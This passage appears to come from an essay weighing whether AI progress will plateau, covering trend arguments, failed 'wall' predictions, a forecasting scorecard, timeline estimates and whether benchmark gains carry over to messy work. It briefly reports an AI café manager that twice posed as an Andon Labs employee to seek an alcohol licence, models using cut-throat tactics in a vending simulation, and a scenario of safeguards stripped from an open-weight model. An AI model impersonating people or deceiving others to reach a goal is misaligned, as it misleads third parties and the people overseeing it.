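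Existing models would stay dangerous in the wrong hands. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and models at least that capable will still exist if progress stops. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In "Decentralised Mayhem", a research collective breaks the safeguards of such a model, and uncensored versions spread online. Hackers then use them for automated attacks that overwhelm shops, delivery networks and local governments.

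Falling prices would help attackers too. If costs fell fivefold a year, an attack that needs $1 million of computing today would need $8,000 in three years. Defenders would get the same discount, and in "Slow Burn" they use it to find and fix flaws about as fast as attackers exploit them. Large companies might manage that, but a town council with ten-year-old software and no security staff probably wouldn't.

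## How forecasters weigh a plateau against the trend

Most people who publish forecasts about AI expect it to keep improving for at least the next few years. Their argument, called the trend-continuation view, has three premises in its simplest form.

1. The inputs behind past gains, mainly computing power, data and research effort, are still growing.
2. The trend has survived changes of method. When pretraining brought smaller gains, developers turned to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and models kept improving.
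3. People have predicted a wall repeatedly since 2022, and progress has continued each time.

Therefore, the recent rate of improvement is the best guide to the next few years.

Todd made a similar argument in March 2025. He expected pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference compute and the software around agents to keep producing gains through 2028, and all four were still doing so as of October 2026.

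### How far the argument reaches

The inputs are growing now, and demand for them is strong. In July 2026 the podcaster Rob Wiblin reported in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the cost of renting an H100 chip had risen 50% since December, although old chips normally get cheaper. But growth in training compute could slow sharply by about 2030, so today's growth supports a forecast for 2027 much better than one for 2030. Wiblin also expects slower progress after 2030 unless developers find something new.

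In January, Wiblin argued that more than half of the gains of 2025 might have come from letting models think for longer, in which case AI could end up costing more than the people it replaced. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then found that the cost of a successful answer on METR's tasks had stayed at around 3% of the human cost, even as the tasks got longer. This persuaded Wiblin to drop most of his objection, though it is one analysis of one benchmark.

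Reasoning models are the only clear case since ChatGPT of a new method taking over when an old one faded, and one success is little evidence that the next attempt will work. The improvement in agents in late 2025 is better evidence that the trend will continue, because it didn't depend on a lucky invention. Wiblin saw no progress on the supposed obstacles, such as models' inability to keep learning on the job, but more data and compute made mistakes rare enough for agents to finish long tasks.

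Failed predictions of a plateau are the weakest support for expecting the trend to continue. A trend ends only once, so every earlier prediction of its end fails, whether the trend has one year left or twenty. We would also know no more about 2027 if a hundred commentators had predicted a plateau in 2022 instead of a few.

The time a trend has lasted does provide some evidence. For someone who knows nothing else about the trend, a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance that it ends within the next k years, after lasting n years, at

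k / (n + k + 1)

| Trend | Years so far | Ends within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in deep learning since 2012 | 14 | 6% | 17% | 40% |
| Growth in time horizons since 2019 | 7 | 11% | 27% | 56% |
| The faster pace since 2024 | 2 | 25% | 50% | 77% |

A trend can end in a slowdown rather than a plateau, so the chance of a plateau is lower than these figures. The rule also doesn't account for causes, including the limits on chips and money that should tighten from 2028. Still, it shows how much a forecast's reliability depends on which trend it extends. A forecast that AI will be better in a year is fairly safe. It is riskier to forecast that AI will improve at the 2026 pace until 2030, because that forecast relies on two years of data.

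### Three predictions of a wall

In his March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", published in the magazine Nautilus, Gary Marcus argued that neural networks were good at rough pattern-matching but too unreliable for work where mistakes have serious consequences. He also argued that scaling laws were only observations and might stop holding, and that AI would need to combine neural networks with the explicit rules of older programs.

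Marcus was right that reliability would remain a problem, since models still make things up. His proposed remedy has been partly adopted, because agents now write and run ordinary programs to do what a network does badly. But progress didn't stall. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later and GPT-4 the following March. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and by November 2026 the longest horizon was about 600 times as long.

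More claims of a slowdown appeared in November 2024. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off.

These reports were largely right about pretraining. Orion, which OpenAI released as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, was expensive and only modestly better. But developers had already begun to scale up reasoning. Wiblin notes that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index became two to three times faster from September 2024, two months before the reports appeared. In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

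The third wave began in August 2025, when many users took GPT-5's disappointing launch as evidence that progress was running out. There was some support for this view. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that month, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for expecting an 8-hour time horizon by then. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes, and Greenblatt saw no very large jumps despite much bigger training runs. Yet horizons had been doubling faster in 2025, about every 135 days compared with roughly 210 historically.

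Opinion of AI agents changed within months. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called them "slop" and thought they needed another decade of work. In December, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Claude Opus 4.5 similarly impressed tens of thousands of other programmers.

All three waves had a real basis, whether in a weakness, a fading method or a product that fell short of its publicity. The mistake was to assume that progress would therefore stop across the whole frontier.

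People who extend trends have also been wrong. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI takes over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, checked its numbers for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the figure to about 75%.

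Short trends are especially unreliable. In July 2026 Wiblin calculated that Anthropic's revenue was growing fast enough to multiply 85-fold in a year. At that rate it would equal the whole world's GDP in early 2028, but Wiblin warned against taking such a short trend literally. In the third quarter revenue grew by 47%, a rate that would multiply it less than fivefold in a year. Growth had slowed sharply, but Anthropic was still one of the fastest-growing large companies in history.

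### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by several groups, including superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Many of the forecasts came from a standing panel that Todd joined in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
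| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | Reached 3 hours in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
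| Frontier AI revenue, end of 2026 | $225 billion (Todd) | Probably lower |
| Effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | Not large (Todd and most forecasters) | Not large |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that extending the leaders' six-month predictions to a range of six to 18 months would have worked pretty well.

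The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions with a million-dollar prize each, until about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted rapid progress in mathematics, a forecast Marcus called "pure fantasy".

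Todd traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% may expect 6% next, but if each improvement doubles the score, it will reach 8%.

Todd expected most of the economy to carry on much as normal for a while, and so far it has. His revenue forecast looks too high, because even if Anthropic grew by 47% for another quarter, its and OpenAI's combined annualised revenue would reach only about $150 billion. The July total of $100 billion may also have been a little high, because lower figures for OpenAI emerged in October. But the latest figures add up to about $118 billion, which is still above the superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion.

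Todd's summary that "almost everyone underestimated it" needs some qualification. Epoch AI examined survey forecasts for the end of 2025 and found that the median was nearly exact on FrontierMath, at 40% against an actual 40.7%, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Todd's FrontierMath forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was therefore lower than the survey's median forecast for the end of 2025. Cotra also did better than her median guess of 24 hours suggests, because she gave a one-in-five chance of a time horizon above about 40 hours, roughly what METR reported in November.

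The misses are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because many share one cause. Forecasters were slow to believe that progress had sped up, so they underestimated gains in mathematics, programming and time horizons together. A forecaster who learned only to guess higher would overestimate all three when progress next slowed.

### What the published probabilities mean

Few people have estimated the probability of a plateau. The OECD declined to rank its four scenarios, but *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), by the German non-profit appliedAI Institute, gives a plateau a 5% chance over the 36 months from August 2026. It gives progress at the recent pace a 50% chance and faster progress 45%.

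That 5% is for an unusually long plateau, in which frontier models in 2029 are only marginally better than those of 2026. If models improved for two years and then stopped for one, that year could count as a plateau by the usual definition, but the full three years would probably fit appliedAI's "continued pace" better. The chance of a one-year plateau must therefore be higher than 5%. The three outcomes also leave no obvious place for a slowdown, such as progress falling to half its recent speed.

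Most other published forecasts are about when very powerful AI will arrive. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose.

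Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because METR assessed that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. They calculate that AI's own contribution made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They were right to change their minds after such a surprise, but the surprise also shows that their model had missed something important. Their simpler methods give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

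Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast in the same week. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

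In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%. He defines this as a feedback loop in AI research that produces systems better than any human expert. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of the same explosion above 50%. According to Patel's summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows development.

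| Forecaster | Event | Probability or date | Assumes no deliberate slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| appliedAI Institute | Only marginal improvement over 36 months | 5% | Not stated |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Yes |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Yes |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Not stated |
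| Erdil | Intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 | Not stated |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | Not stated |
| Christiano | AI able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year | Yes |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless, because they refer to different events. The 2027 and 2040 dates come from rival theories about whether AI research can speed itself up. If it can, very powerful AI will probably arrive well before the midpoint of 2033 or 2034, and if it can't, Erdil's reasoning points to a later date.

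Forecasts also rest on different assumptions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slows down, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it. The overall chance is then 45%. Averaging the 60% with someone else's overall figure would mix a conditional probability with an unconditional one.

The forecasts are also not independent. Lifland and colleagues rely on METR's assessment of Anthropic, and so does Patel. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, helped Patel research and write his essay. If METR's redacted evidence turned out to be misleading, several forecasts would have to change at once.

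A late date also doesn't imply a plateau. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed. A median of 2040 is compatible with a plateau of several years, but it is equally compatible with steady improvement.

The assumption of no deliberate slowdown leaves out the events that these forecasters are worst at predicting. Nardo (2026) finds in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that their technical forecasts held up much better than their political and cultural ones. *AI 2027*, for instance, predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but DeepSeek and its rivals still compete independently. A good record on benchmarks therefore helps little in judging the chance that a ban, a war over Taiwan or a loss of funding stops progress.

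### Do gains on checkable tasks carry over?

Much of the remaining disagreement is about work that software can't grade. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review called how well gains on checkable tasks carry over to other work the central question raised by METR's November update. If they carry over poorly, progress could stop in most office work while the trend on METR's chart kept rising.

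The available tests give very different impressions. One that Wiblin describes, OpenAI's GDPval, consists of well-specified computer tasks from 44 professions. In September 2025, the best models beat experienced professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026, graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. But AI systems did the later grading, and well-specified tasks are only part of a job.

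On Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending-machine business. The best models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later, a tenfold increase. The test's creators think a good human player could make over $60,000, so the best models went from under 2% of a good human result to about 17%. Some recent models did worse because their training had made them less willing to use cut-throat tactics, so the scores partly measure ethics.

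Models do worse on longer, messier work. AA-Briefcase gives them a month's work in fields such as product management, with thousands of disorganised files and competing demands. Claude Fable 5 ranked first in July, but it fully completed tasks only about 3% of the time.

Andon Labs has gone furthest by putting AI models in charge of a real café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and sold more than $10,000 worth of coffee and pastries. It also ordered 120 eggs although the café had nowhere to cook them, and twice posed as an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence. The shop's AI manager handles daily operations reasonably well but does almost no long-term planning.

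Wiblin sees AI clearly improving at messy work but says nobody can yet tell whether the gap between messy and checkable work is growing or shrinking. There is no common scale for measuring both. AI companies may know more from their own experiments about how far training carries over, but as of July Wiblin knew of none that had published the answer.

Patel thinks progress on checkable tasks could carry over to other work indirectly. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he accepts that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't replace his video editor. But he argues that AI research has many checkable measures, such as how well a model predicts unfamiliar text or how quickly it masters a new video game. AI that excelled at this research could invent better ways of learning, which tend to be useful everywhere. For example, researchers invented the transformer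 for translation, and it now also generates images and computer code.

In an essay on mathematics that Patel quotes, Toby Ord finds very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or discover profound new fields. Patel replies that these abilities matter less in AI research, where a method that works is valuable even if nobody has a theory of why. That is a good answer for improving an existing kind of model, but it is less convincing if further progress needs a new idea of what to measure.

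Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, made that objection, arguing that most of the work lies in turning a vague goal into a measure that models can't cheat, and in finding the data to do so. In reply, Patel draws on a study he commissioned with tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. It found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better network designs did. Most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating synthetic data, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields. This answers Wu fairly well for pretraining. But for law or medicine, developers still pay outside experts to write and grade tasks, which suggests that AI researchers can't yet supply everything the models need.

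Wiblin would update his views a great deal if Andon Labs' businesses began to make a profit in competition with human managers. By July, the café's bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, and the shop's from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three.
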